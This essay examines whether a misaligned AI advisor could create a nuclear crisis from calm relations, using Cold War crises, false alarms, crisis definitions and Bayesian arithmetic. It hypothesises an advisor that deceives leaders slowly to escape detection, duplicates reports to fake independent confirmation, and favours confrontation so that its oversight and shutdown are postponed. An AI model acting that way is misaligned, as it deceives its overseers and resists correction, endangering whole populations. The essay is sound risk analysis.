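# Whether an AI advisor could manufacture a nuclear crisis from peacetime conditions

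## Background: AI advisors, 1962, 1983 and the two answers

An AI advisor is an artificial intelligence system that supplies national leaders or their staff with assessments, summaries or recommendations but cannot itself give orders. Governments already use such systems, including in and around the organisations that run their nuclear forces. An advisor could mislead its readers about a rival state's intentions, and in a standoff like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that would clearly add to the danger. It is much less clear whether misleading advice could start a standoff between nuclear powers whose relations are calm. Nobody has tested that question directly. The relevant evidence comes from past crises, most of them older than the technology, and from research on how AI systems behave and how far people trust them.

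### What an AI advisor is and why one might mislead

AI advisors include a chatbot that helps an analyst identify a ship's cargo and a program that condenses the day's intelligence reports for a president's staff, but not a machine that launches missiles. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders reportedly considered such a machine, nicknamed the Dead Hand, which would have fired the surviving missiles if it could not reach the political leadership. They seem to have preferred a version that kept a human in the loop, according to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a paper from the American research institute RAND.

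Diplomacy so far has also dealt with launch decisions. In late 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should never have the power to decide on a nuclear launch. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* defends that agreement, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear* (2025) proposes extending it to all nuclear-armed states. Even if extended, the agreement would not cover advice, because a president who reads a machine-written summary and then personally gives the order has complied with it.

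A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment differs from ordinary error and from hacking. A chatbot that misreads a shipping document may err in the other direction next time, whereas a misaligned advisor's errors would lean toward whatever it was pursuing. In a hacked system, the aims belong to the intruder. Unintended behaviour does occur. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, had both disclosed that their systems broke into other companies' networks during routine internal tests. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, likens those tests to a guided missile that veers off course after launch, and objects to talk of computers with bad intentions. That objection matters less here than it might seem, because an advisor would only have to steer its readers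 persistently, whether or not it can intend anything. The more important reservation is that breaking into a network during a test is very different from misleading a government for months.

A misaligned AI system might want a confrontation between states if its aims depended on staying in operation. Governments that trust one another can agree to inspect, restrict or shut down AI systems, while governments in a confrontation are more likely to rush their systems into service and put off oversight. The system would have less reason to want war itself, because a nuclear exchange would destroy the power stations and data centres it runs on. This is reasoning about incentives, and nobody has observed an AI system acting on such a motive.

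### 1962: a crisis about real missiles

During 1962 the Soviet Union shipped nuclear-capable missiles and tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba, hoping to improve its nuclear position against the United States. On 14 October an American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed the missile sites, and two days later President John F. Kennedy saw the pictures. Almost all of his advisors, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended conventional air strikes. According to the Brookings account, strikes could easily have provoked a nuclear response, perhaps from a submarine commander with a nuclear-tipped torpedo or from Soviet troops near the American base at Guantanamo Bay. Kennedy instead chose a naval quarantine and private diplomacy, offering to remove American missiles from Turkey and never to invade Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles.

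If Kennedy had followed the majority of his advisors, the United States would have bombed Soviet positions without knowing how many warheads were already on the island. An AI advisor that favoured the strikes could have exploited that gap in knowledge. But no advisor, human or machine, had created the dispute. The missiles existed, a camera had photographed them, and any American president would have had to respond in some way. The 1962 crisis is therefore a clear example of a confrontation that bad advice could have worsened, but one case cannot establish that every crisis needs a real object like the missiles.

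### 1983: fear without an attack plan

In November 1983 NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer, which simulated preparations for a nuclear attack. NATO had no plan to attack. According to the Brookings account, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise might hide a real strike and readied nuclear-capable systems, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, recommended against responding in kind. Historians still dispute how frightened the Soviet leadership was. Relations were already bad that year. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to station missiles in Europe within a short flight of Moscow. The case therefore shows, at most, that when relations are already bad, leaders can fear an attack that nobody is preparing.

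### The two answers

One answer is that a misaligned advisor needs an existing confrontation to work with. In the terms used below, it could exploit a crisis but could not manufacture one. Leaders who are not expecting an attack have little reason to believe a report of one, and they have time to ask somebody else. In the middle of a standoff, they already expect the worst and may have only minutes or hours to decide, so even slightly misleading advice can have a large effect. A recent worry about AI advice fits this answer rather well. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them with the authority of objective analysis. If this is the main way such systems mislead, a leader who assumes that the rival is quiet will be told that the rival is quiet.

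The other answer is that advice can create the confrontation. Its defenders can point out that nuclear rivals suspect each other even when relations are calm. Geist and Lohn report that Russia and China both appear to believe that the United States is trying to use AI to threaten the survival of their nuclear forces, and they can hold that belief without a crisis. Yarhi-Milo's point then supports this answer too, because a leader who privately suspects the rival would get that suspicion back from the advisor in what looks like analysis. On this view, the advisor could create a crisis without announcing an attack out of nowhere. It would be enough if its assessments changed what leaders expected, the leaders then took precautions that the rival could see, and the rival responded to those precautions. Any of these conditions might fail, so the answer depends on how likely all three are to hold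 together.

This second position has a forerunner in Cold War strategy, where "catalytic nuclear war" meant a war between two nuclear powers provoked by a third party. Many strategists thought the idea unworkable. *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) acknowledges this but argues that digital technology and a better understanding of human psychology have made it more plausible. In 2016, a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan is a nuclear state too, as Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* recounts. The Israeli Ministry of Defense then exposed the story as fiction. The episode can be cited for either answer, because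 the invented report drew a veiled nuclear threat from a minister without any prior standoff between the two countries, but collapsed as soon as Israel denied it. It is a weak test of AI advice, though, since an advisor inside a government would have more authority than an obscure website and might be harder for outsiders to correct.

In both answers, humans make every important decision. Both are therefore compatible with the prediction in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon".

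### What hangs on the choice

If an AI advisor can only exploit an existing confrontation, the danger is limited to rare, recognisable periods that governments can prepare for. They could agree in advance, for example, that during a crisis no AI assessment reaches a leader until a person has checked it against another source. A misaligned advisor could still spend the years between crises earning trust to use later. If an advisor can manufacture a crisis, the danger is continuous, and that safeguard would start only after the misleading advice had caused it. Checks would have to cover routine peacetime briefings, when staff have the least reason to be suspicious and checking is hardest to justify.

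The second possibility deserves attention even if it looks unlikely on any given day, because calm days far outnumber crisis days. Suppose a decade contains one nuclear crisis as long as the thirteen days of October 1962, and the rest of the decade is calm. That leaves about 3,640 calm days, or 280 for each day of crisis. Even if misleading advice were 280 times less likely to cause a disaster on a calm day than on a crisis day, the calm days would contribute as much danger over the decade. These figures are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real ratio. The view that advice can only exploit an existing crisis amounts to saying that the chance on a calm day is effectively zero, in which case the number of calm days makes no difference.

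### Where forecasts and recent writing place the danger

Geist and Lohn made the early forecast in a paper that grew out of three workshops RAND held in May and June 2017 with nuclear-security professionals and AI researchers. They judged that by 2040 an AI could plausibly advise people on at least some aspects of escalation without any connection to the launchers. They expected this role to follow from success at games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had recently beaten the world champion at Go, and once an AI could play parts of a military wargame better than any human, commanders would probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisors. Geist and Lohn warned that this trust might be unjustified, because there has never been a nuclear exchange for a system to learn from and because an enemy has every incentive to feed it misleading inputs. Some workshop participants could not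 imagine anyone letting a computer influence such decisions, while others could, and the split seemed to be generational.

The participants did not think AI advice was bound to be harmful. They thought a proven advisor might reduce human error, and they expected the danger to be greatest just after a new capability entered service and to fall as the technology matured. That expectation fits an advisor that makes honest mistakes but poorly fits a misaligned one, since a more capable system could also mislead more convincingly. The experts dismissed malevolent AI as a Hollywood nightmare and worried about immaturity and enemy tampering. They also mostly considered situations that were already dangerous. The scenarios that opened the first workshop included a resurgent Russia and a regional nuclear war begun by a collapsing North Korea, and the second workshop discussed AI advice "in crisis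 or conflict". The paper does include "road-to-war" decisions, which come before the fighting, among those that AI might influence, but it does not address whether the advice could start states toward war in the first place.

Eight years later, Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, considers the forecast largely correct, because the major powers increasingly use AI in nuclear command and control for information flows, situational awareness and cybersecurity. These uses fall somewhat short of advice on escalation, although describing a situation is hard to separate from advising on it. Access to AI has also spread. In January 2026 the US defence department announced a strategy to give leading AI models to its three million military and civilian personnel at all classification levels, according to a memo reported by CNN and cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military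 operation over AI-generated information*. Calabria, like the RAND participants, worries most about crises, in which an overconfident leader might believe that a first strike would succeed.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October, also place the danger chiefly inside crises. They argue that ordinary human weaknesses will cause the harm once AI floods leaders with information, even if the AI launches nothing, recommends no strike and intends no harm. Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent supported it. In a separate group, 27.6 percent supported a strike that would kill 2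 million. When respondents saw both options side by side, only 5.1 percent chose the deadlier one, but support for some nuclear strike rose to 40 percent, perhaps because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

The experiment is good evidence that how a choice is presented to people can change their willingness to use nuclear weapons, even when every fact is accurate. It provides little evidence about how a confrontation begins, because participants were told that the war was already under way. They were also members of the public, not leaders. One of Slovic and Lin's examples does not require an existing crisis. It starts with a military exercise in which AI correctly detects missile launchers on the move and a worried official suspects preparations.

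As a real case of false machine output, they point to an incident that Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed on CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air, according to passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo for the analyst who wrote it. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the danger it describes is a clash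 at sea, short of a nuclear alert.

As far as anyone knows, the chatbot in that case was mistaken rather than misaligned. The episode partly supports each answer. The United States and China were not in a standoff over the ship until the false report gave them a reason for one, which supports the view that advice can create a confrontation. But the American forces that nearly acted on the report were already fighting a war in the region, had aircraft and boarding parties nearby, and had every reason to take a nuclear cargo seriously.

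## What counts as calm, as a crisis and as manufacturing one

Both sides can cite the Chinese ship, partly because "calm" and "crisis" are vague. Political scientists have been defining "crisis" since the 1960s, and their definitions settle a small part of the question.

### A crisis depends on what leaders perceive

Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined a crisis as a situation that threatens the high-priority goals of the people in charge, leaves them little time to respond and takes them by surprise. The American decision to defend South Korea in 1950 and the Cuban missile crisis both qualify. Hermann excludes Khrushchev's 1958 ultimatum over Berlin because it gave the Western powers six months to respond.

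*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007), a database of crises, uses a similar definition. It keeps the threat (to "basic values") and the limited time, but leaves out surprise and adds a high probability of military hostilities. This version suits AI advice better. If an advisor had warned of an attack for months, leaders who finally believed it was coming would not be surprised, so Hermann would not call their situation a crisis, though it could be at least as dangerous as one. Hermann calls such situations "reflexive" because leaders who expect a threat have probably prepared a plan and may carry it out almost automatically, faster than they would decide in a crisis.

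Both definitions rest on perception. Hermann argues that leaders act on their interpretation of a situation, whatever an all-knowing observer would make of it. Brecher and Wilkenfeld define a crisis by how a state's highest-level decision-makers see things. Neither definition requires the threat to be real, so an advisor that convinced a president that a rival would attack within days would have put the president's country in a crisis, even if the rival's troops were all in barracks. Brecher and Wilkenfeld also say that the perception must derive from a change in the state's external or internal environment, and a false report may or may not count as one. But broadly, misleading advice can by definition create a crisis in one capital. Whether a president would believe the advice in calm conditions is a factual question.

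The leaders would have to be wrong about the time available as well as the danger. Hermann discusses situations in which a serious threat comes as a surprise but leaves plenty of time to respond. Officials then search widely for information and are still bound by the usual administrative procedures. In February 1947, for example, Britain told the United States that it would soon stop supporting Greece, and American officials spent the following weeks on the thinking that led to the Marshall Plan. Officials would probably investigate a false report of a danger some months away in the same way, which a misleading advisor would most want to avoid.

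Hermann also thinks researchers can measure threat, time and surprise separately from what leaders believe. If a false warning succeeded, leaders would have perceived much more danger than investigators could later measure.

### One capital, both capitals and nuclear forces

One government's fear is not enough to create a confrontation. The current International Crisis Behavior Project database, *Version 16* (2025), includes a separate file on "one-sided" crises, which one state perceives and its adversary does not. In *One-Sided Crises in the International System*, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld (1999) identified 109 of these between 1918 and 1994 and found that they were less likely to escalate to violence, even after allowing for other known predictors of violence. They had expected this because the two sides do not share a belief that fighting is likely.

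This finding supports the view that advice can only exploit an existing confrontation. If an advisor misled one leadership, the rival would still have no reason to fight, and the alarm might well pass. But a crisis that began in one capital and spread to the other would presumably count as two-sided, so the figures may leave out the sequence that matters most here. The project also defines a one-sided crisis as a response to something the adversary said or did. Those words or actions were real, even if the frightened government misread them, so the data are little help in judging how leaders respond to an act that never took place.

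The crisis would spread to the rival government only if its leaders also perceived a threat, and a real alert by the first government could be enough to cause that.

A crisis is nuclear only if at least one side considers nuclear use likely enough to change the readiness of its nuclear forces or to threaten their use. Had the Americans boarded the Chinese ship, Washington and Beijing might both have perceived a crisis, but not necessarily a nuclear one. The Pakistani minister's reply to the invented Israeli threat in 2016 is hard to classify because it contained a veiled nuclear threat, yet there is little sign that Pakistan's leaders felt short of time or close to war. Evidence that advice can alarm one government therefore does not show that it can bring two governments to a nuclear alert.

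### Four starting points

"Calm" is harder to define, since rivals keep weapons pointed at each other even when relations are at their best. The political scientist Patrick Morgan's distinction between general and immediate deterrence helps. In *General deterrence*, Morgan (2009) says that general deterrence is present when at least one of two opponents would consider attacking if a suitable occasion arose, the other keeps forces and issues warnings to prevent this, and the would-be attacker never gets beyond preliminary thoughts. Immediate deterrence is his term for the use of threats in a specific, immediate situation, when somebody appears to have a particular attack in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union practised general deterrence for decades and immediate deterrence for a few weeks at a time.

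With this distinction, one can put the conditions from which a crisis might start in order.

| Starting point | What leaders think | Deterrence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace between states that are not rivals | Neither side would consider attacking the other | None needed | United States and France |
| Calm between rivals | An attack is conceivable, but neither side expects or prepares for one soon | General | United States and Soviet Union, 1988 |
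| Tension | At least one side thinks an attack could come soon and takes precautions, but no particular attack seems to be under way | General, under strain | United States and Soviet Union, early 1983 |
| Open confrontation | One side is considering a particular attack, or the other side believes it is | Immediate | United States and Soviet Union, October 1962 |

The boundaries are rough, and Morgan concedes that general deterrence is ambiguous and hard to analyse. Still, the table helps locate the disagreement, which is mainly about the step from calm to open confrontation. Few people would worry that an AI advisor could persuade an American president that France was about to attack. Hermann observes that leaders who lack information in a crisis tend to fall back on their earlier judgment of whether the other state is friendly or hostile. That tendency would make it harder for an advisor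 to raise alarm about a friendly state and easier to raise alarm about a rival, even in a period of calm.

A government can take that step by mistake if it comes to believe a rival is planning an attack and tries to deter it. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, warns that trying to deter an adversary who was not inclined to act can be useless or even provocative. Schaub's example is Khrushchev, who put missiles in Cuba partly to prevent an American invasion he believed was coming. The example suggests that a wrong belief about a rival's intentions can lead to a visible and dangerous precaution. It does not show that the belief can arise in calm conditions, because the United States had backed an invasion of Cuba by exiles the year before.

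### Triggering, exploiting and manufacturing

Misleading advice could play three parts in a crisis, distinguished by whether the crisis would have occurred without the advice.

- An advisor exploits a crisis if the confrontation already existed and the advice made it worse or sent it in another direction.
- It triggers a crisis if the advice set the crisis off, but something else would probably have done so before long.
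- It manufactures a crisis if relations were calm and, without the advice, there would have been no crisis.

These definitions don't cover an advisor that turns tension into a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. That is more than exploiting or triggering, but it is not manufacturing, because the advisor did not start from calm. Such a case would weaken the view that advice needs an existing confrontation to cause a crisis, but it would not prove that calm offers no protection.

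Nobody can rerun history, so the test gives only probabilities. Suppose, in an invented example, that two calm rivals have a 2 percent chance of a crisis in a given year, and that misleading advice raises it to 10 percent. If a crisis then occurs, the chance that it would not have happened without the advice is (10 − 2)/10, or 80 percent, assuming that the advice never prevents a crisis. If the rivals are already tense, and the advice raises the chance of a crisis from 40 to 48 percent, it adds the same eight percentage points, but the chance that it made the difference is only 8/48, or about 17 percent. A crisis that follows misleading advice is therefore more likely to have been caused by the advisor in calm conditions than in tense ones, even if such crises are rarer.

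Investigators would probably underestimate the advisor's part in a crisis. Lebow's *Between Peace and War* (2020, updated from the 1981 edition) cites experiments in which people raised their estimates of an outcome's probability once it had occurred. Lebow argues that if the 1962 missile crisis had led to war, historians would have described the war as the natural result of nearly twenty years of hostility, with the arms race and ideology among its underlying causes. Any two nuclear rivals have similar grievances, so a manufactured crisis between them would also look inevitable afterwards. Investigators could also overestimate the advisor's part, since a government embarrassed by its own decisions might be glad to blame a machine.

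### Crises that people create on purpose

Lebow sorts crises into three types. In a "justification of hostility" crisis, leaders have already decided on war and create a crisis to justify it. They stir up public opinion, make demands the other side cannot accept, deny their real aims and then treat the refusal as grounds for war. In July 1914, for instance, Austria-Hungary used the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand as a pretext for its ultimatum to Serbia. A "spinoff" crisis grows out of a war or crisis with a third country. For example, Germany came into confrontation with the neutral United States after a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania* in 1915. In a "brinkmanship" crisis, a state forces a confrontation, hoping its opponent will back down.

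The Chinese ship came close to causing a spinoff of the American war with Iran, because China was not in that war.

Justification of hostility is the most interesting type here because it shows that people can create a crisis deliberately. It is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because in these crises leaders do the deceiving, and they usually deceive the public. In September 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt told Americans that a German submarine had fired on the destroyer *Greer* without warning. He left out that the *Greer* had been tracking the submarine and reporting its position to a British aircraft. Roosevelt could give the navy orders, and ordinary Americans had few ways to check his story. An AI advisor that deceives a leader commands nobody, and the leader controls intelligence agencies and embassies that could contradict it. The leader also has a strong interest in the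 truth, since a leader who mistakes a peaceful rival for an attacker could lose everything.

In one respect, however, a deceived leader is more dangerous than a lying one. Leaders who invent a threat know it isn't real and can stop once they have what they wanted, but a leader who sincerely believes in the threat has no such stopping point. Allies would find the deceived leader's alarm convincing because it was real, and a rival who intercepted the government's private messages would find the same fear in them.

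A leader who already wanted a war might welcome a false report without looking at it closely. The advisor would then at most have triggered the crisis rather than manufactured it, because the leader would presumably have found another pretext.

An advisor could mislead leaders about an opportunity as well as a threat. Ben-Yehuda's *Opportunity crises* compares 106 "opportunity" crises with 187 "threat" crises from 1918 to 1994 in the same international database. An advisor might wrongly assure leaders that a rival was too weak or distracted to resist a bold move. The leaders would feel safe making the move, and the rival would be the one to perceive a crisis. Calm leaders who would doubt a report of an attack may find good news easier to accept.

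### Two hard cases

Suppose two rivals share a strait under an agreement that expires in October. Both are reinforcing their coastal forces, and diplomats put the chance of an autumn standoff at 80 percent. In April, one side's AI advisor falsely reports that the other is about to seize the strait, and the standoff begins six months early.

The April crisis would not have happened without the advice, but a similar one probably would have happened in October. The advisor is therefore best described as having triggered the crisis. It could not have manufactured it, because relations were already tense. The early start may still have mattered. Lebow criticises a tradition, going back to the ancient Greek historian Thucydides, in which the immediate causes of a war affect only its timing. Lebow argues that a crisis can be a turning point and that its outcome can depend on who happens to be in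 office. In the invented case, there was a 20 percent chance of no standoff at all without the advice, and six more months might have brought a new government or a renewed agreement.

The other case begins in calm. For two years, an advisor's routine assessments make a rival look slightly more hostile than it is. No single assessment is alarming, but the government reading them grows colder toward the rival and spends more on defence, and the rival does the same. By the end of the second year, relations are tense. Two warships then collide by accident, the advisor falsely reports that the collision was deliberate, and both sides put forces on alert.

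The advisor manufactured the crisis if relations would have stayed calm without its misleading advice. This counterfactual test compares a world with the advice to a world without it, so it should start when the advice began, two years before the collision. If the test started in the week of the collision, the advisor would count only as having exploited existing tension, and any advisor could avoid being classed as manufacturing a crisis by working slowly.

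This case is a problem for both sides of the argument. Someone who holds that an advisor needs an existing confrontation would be right about the final week, but that view is reassuring only if the advisor cannot create the confrontation itself. Someone who holds that advice can manufacture a crisis would have to explain how the deception lasted two years. They would also have trouble proving that the advice caused the crisis, because elections, trade disputes and other governments also affect relations over so long a period. By then some of the hostility would be real, because the rival would have built up its forces and even accurate reports of the buildup would be alarming. If officials discovered the deception at that point and switched the advisor off, the tension would remain.

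### Where the nuclear pairs stand in late 2026

India and Pakistan belong in the tension category. They fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir and India struck targets in Pakistan. During the fighting, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that it had met. A ceasefire ended the fighting but did not resolve the dispute over Kashmir.

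The United States and North Korea also fit best under tension. They never replaced the 1953 armistice with a peace treaty, they exchanged nuclear threats in 2017, and a 2022 North Korean law allows nuclear use if the leadership judges that an attack on it is imminent. The evidence for these two pairs is older than for the others, so their placement is less certain.

Relations between the United States and Russia are harder to classify, but are perhaps best described as calm between the presidents and tense below them. On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a time frame, and that American allies are uneasy about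 how close Trump has become to Putin. These leaders do not expect to attack one another soon. But Russia is still at war with Ukraine, and the limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals have expired. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump let New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expire earlier in the year and turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits. No negotiations on a replacement are under way.

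Brecher and Wilkenfeld define a crisis by what the highest leaders perceive, so the mood between presidents matters a good deal. That mood can change quickly, and the officers and analysts who write the briefings may never have shared it.

The United States and China are the closest of the four pairs to calm, although Taiwan keeps them close to tension. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that the Shenzhen text mentions neither Taiwan, where Chinese jets practise for an invasion, nor the wars in Ukraine and Iran. China has also long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. But eight days before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that the three governments were discussing a mutual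 commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals.

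## The argument that warnings fail in quiet times

The view that an AI advisor can only exploit an existing confrontation assumes that calm would protect a country from bad advice. The usual argument for this is that people disbelieve surprising news, so leaders would disbelieve a false warning in quiet times.

1. Leaders judge a warning partly by what they already expect.
2. In calm periods they do not expect an attack.
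3. They therefore doubt a false warning and check it, and the check shows that it is false.
4. Misleading advice alone therefore cannot produce a crisis from calm.

The history of nuclear false alarms supports the claim about checking fairly well, at least for alarms about missiles in flight. The conclusion is weaker because it treats something unlikely as impossible.

### How much expectations count

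Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much leaders' expectations should count. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds of attack after a report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the attack is real ÷ chance of the report if it is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that a rival is preparing an attack is 1 in 100,000 in a quiet week and 1 in 50 in a confrontation. Suppose also that each report of preparations is ten times more likely if the rival is preparing an attack than if it isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by ten.

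| Independent reports | Chance of attack, quiet week | Chance of attack, confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 67% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 9% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 99.95% |

During a confrontation, two reports are enough for a leader to judge an attack more likely than not, but in a quiet week it takes five to reach even odds. Even if the chance of an attack in a quiet week were twenty times higher, the leader would still need four reports.

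The American warning system once used a rough version of this reasoning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites the nuclear-command expert Bruce Blair on how NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, judged whether an attack was under way. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and "strategic intelligence", the general judgment of how likely an attack was at the time. Positive signs from any two justified high confidence in an attack. In a severe crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from either the satellites or the radars could be enough to produce high confidence, whereas in calm conditions both would have to be wrong at once.

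Blair's account supports the claim that expectations matter, but it also points to the main objection, which is that the argument treats leaders' expectations as fixed when an AI advisor's everyday work is to shape them. The advisor would help write the strategic intelligence. If its assessments persuaded analysts that an attack was likely, they would supply one of the two signs NORAD needed, and an ordinary technical fault could supply the other. However, Blair was describing Cold War practice, and current procedures are secret.

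Leaders also do not need to think an attack is likely before they take precautions. Suppose that being caught unprepared would be 200 times as bad as taking a needless precaution. The precaution is then worth taking once the chance of attack passes 0.5 percent. In a quiet week, three reports are enough to push a leader's estimate past that threshold. The leader would still be 99 percent sure that no attack was coming, but would take the precaution anyway, and the rival might see it.

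### Five reports from one system

The table holds only if the reports are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the others more likely. Suppose instead that one AI advisor produces five briefings that reach a leader in a quiet week, apparently from five different sources. If all five rest on the same mistake, together they provide only as much evidence as one report, and the chance of attack is about 1 in 10,000. A leader who believed the briefings were independent would put it at 1 in 2, which is 5,000 times too high.

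The error is even larger if the advisor is misaligned and would have sent the same reports whether or not the rival was preparing anything. Such reports are not evidence either way, so the leader should still put the chance at 1 in 100,000.

A leader who knows that the reports share a source can guard against this. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the advisor has gone wrong in a way that makes it produce such warnings regardless of the facts. Then the warnings, however many arrive, can be at most 1,000 times as likely in a real attack as in peace. In a quiet week, this keeps the chance of attack at or below about 1 percent. One confirming report from a separate source would raise it to 9 percent, more than any number of further reports from the advisor could.

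The protection that calm offers therefore depends on whether leaders know where their information comes from. Leaders who miscount their sources can reason well from their expectations and still be badly wrong. Whether several agencies would actually depend on the same AI is a separate question about how governments work.

### Whether calm leaders expect no attack

States rarely start wars because they fear that an enemy is about to strike. According to a Carnegie Council essay, a 1995 study by the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three such "preemptive" wars in the past century: the First World War, the Chinese intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The essay attributes this to uncertainty, since rivals can seldom tell whether each other's preparations are aggressive or defensive. All three wars began when a crisis or another war was already under way. A leader who knew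 this history would be right to doubt a warning of a sudden attack, and even one who believed it would probably not strike first. But Reiter counted only wars, so his study would not include a nuclear crisis in which a frightened government put its nuclear forces on alert and later stood them down.

Wars of every kind are more common between rivals than between other states. William Thompson, a political scientist who catalogued rivalries, found that rivals stood on opposite sides in roughly three-quarters of the wars between states since 1816. A warning about a rival therefore deserves more attention than the same warning about a state that is not a rival. But even with a rival, the chance of a crisis is low before the warning is considered. Barrett and colleagues estimate how often the United States and Russia have a crisis using figures from Martin Hellman, an engineer who has written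 on nuclear risk. The estimate is one crisis in 50 years if only the Cuban missile crisis counts, and three if less certain cases are included. At one in 50 years, a crisis begins in about one week in 2,600.

Soviet military doctrine is perhaps the clearest evidence that a nuclear power can believe it will not be attacked in quiet times. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, concluded that Soviet planners did not seem very worried about a surprise attack until the later 1970s. Their doctrine held that a nuclear war would probably grow in stages, from a major political crisis to conventional fighting, then to nuclear war within a region such as Europe, and finally to an exchange between the two homelands. They built their forces accordingly. Most of their missile submarines were in port, their long-range bombers might have needed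 days to prepare, and the whole force needed several days to reach full wartime readiness, but land-based missiles in silos stayed ready to launch within minutes. The Board suggested that the Soviet leadership may have relied on the openness of American society, and on its own spies, to reveal any preparations for an attack.

An official who reported an attack out of nowhere to these leaders would have contradicted their theory of how nuclear wars begin. But in less than a decade, they went from thinking such an attack unlikely to preparing for one. The Board found that from the late 1970s they increasingly feared an American first strike, possibly under cover of a routine exercise. They recalled reservists, practised surviving a sudden attack and had the KGB, the Soviet security service, run a computer model to warn them of one.

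This change weakens the claim that calm leaders do not expect an attack, because it shows that a government can come to expect one when none is coming. But it is poor evidence that misleading advice could cause such a change. The Soviet leaders were reacting to real events, including an American military build-up and new missiles in Europe that, by their calculations, cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The change also took years. It is also unclear how afraid they were. American intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that the Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought those estimates far too confident, but offered its own account only as a plausible reading of incomplete evidence.

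### How past alarms ended

The claim that leaders and their staff check surprising warnings is easier to test, because several alarms about missiles in flight are now fairly well documented.

| Alarm | Relations at the time | What the warning system showed | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | Strained | As many as 2,200 Soviet missiles | Six to eight minutes | Other sensors showed no launches |
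| United States, 3 June 1980 | Poor, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | 2 missiles, then 200, then other numbers | 33 minutes | Sensors showed nothing and the displays disagreed |
| United States, 6 June 1980 | The same | About 2,000 missiles | 17 minutes | Sensors showed nothing, and staff were already looking for the fault |
| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Very tense | One American missile, then four more | About five minutes | The duty officer judged it false, and radars showed nothing |
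| Russia, 25 January 1995 | Calm | One missile off Norway | Minutes | Russian officers tracked it and saw the mistake |

In 1979, an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow reached NORAD's live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. During the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the president's nuclear command aircraft, without him on board. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's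 *November 9, 1979*, or six, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the error, probably from American newspapers, and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply was curt, and the Soviets said so. The false warning in Washington alarmed Moscow and led to an exchange of irritable letters.

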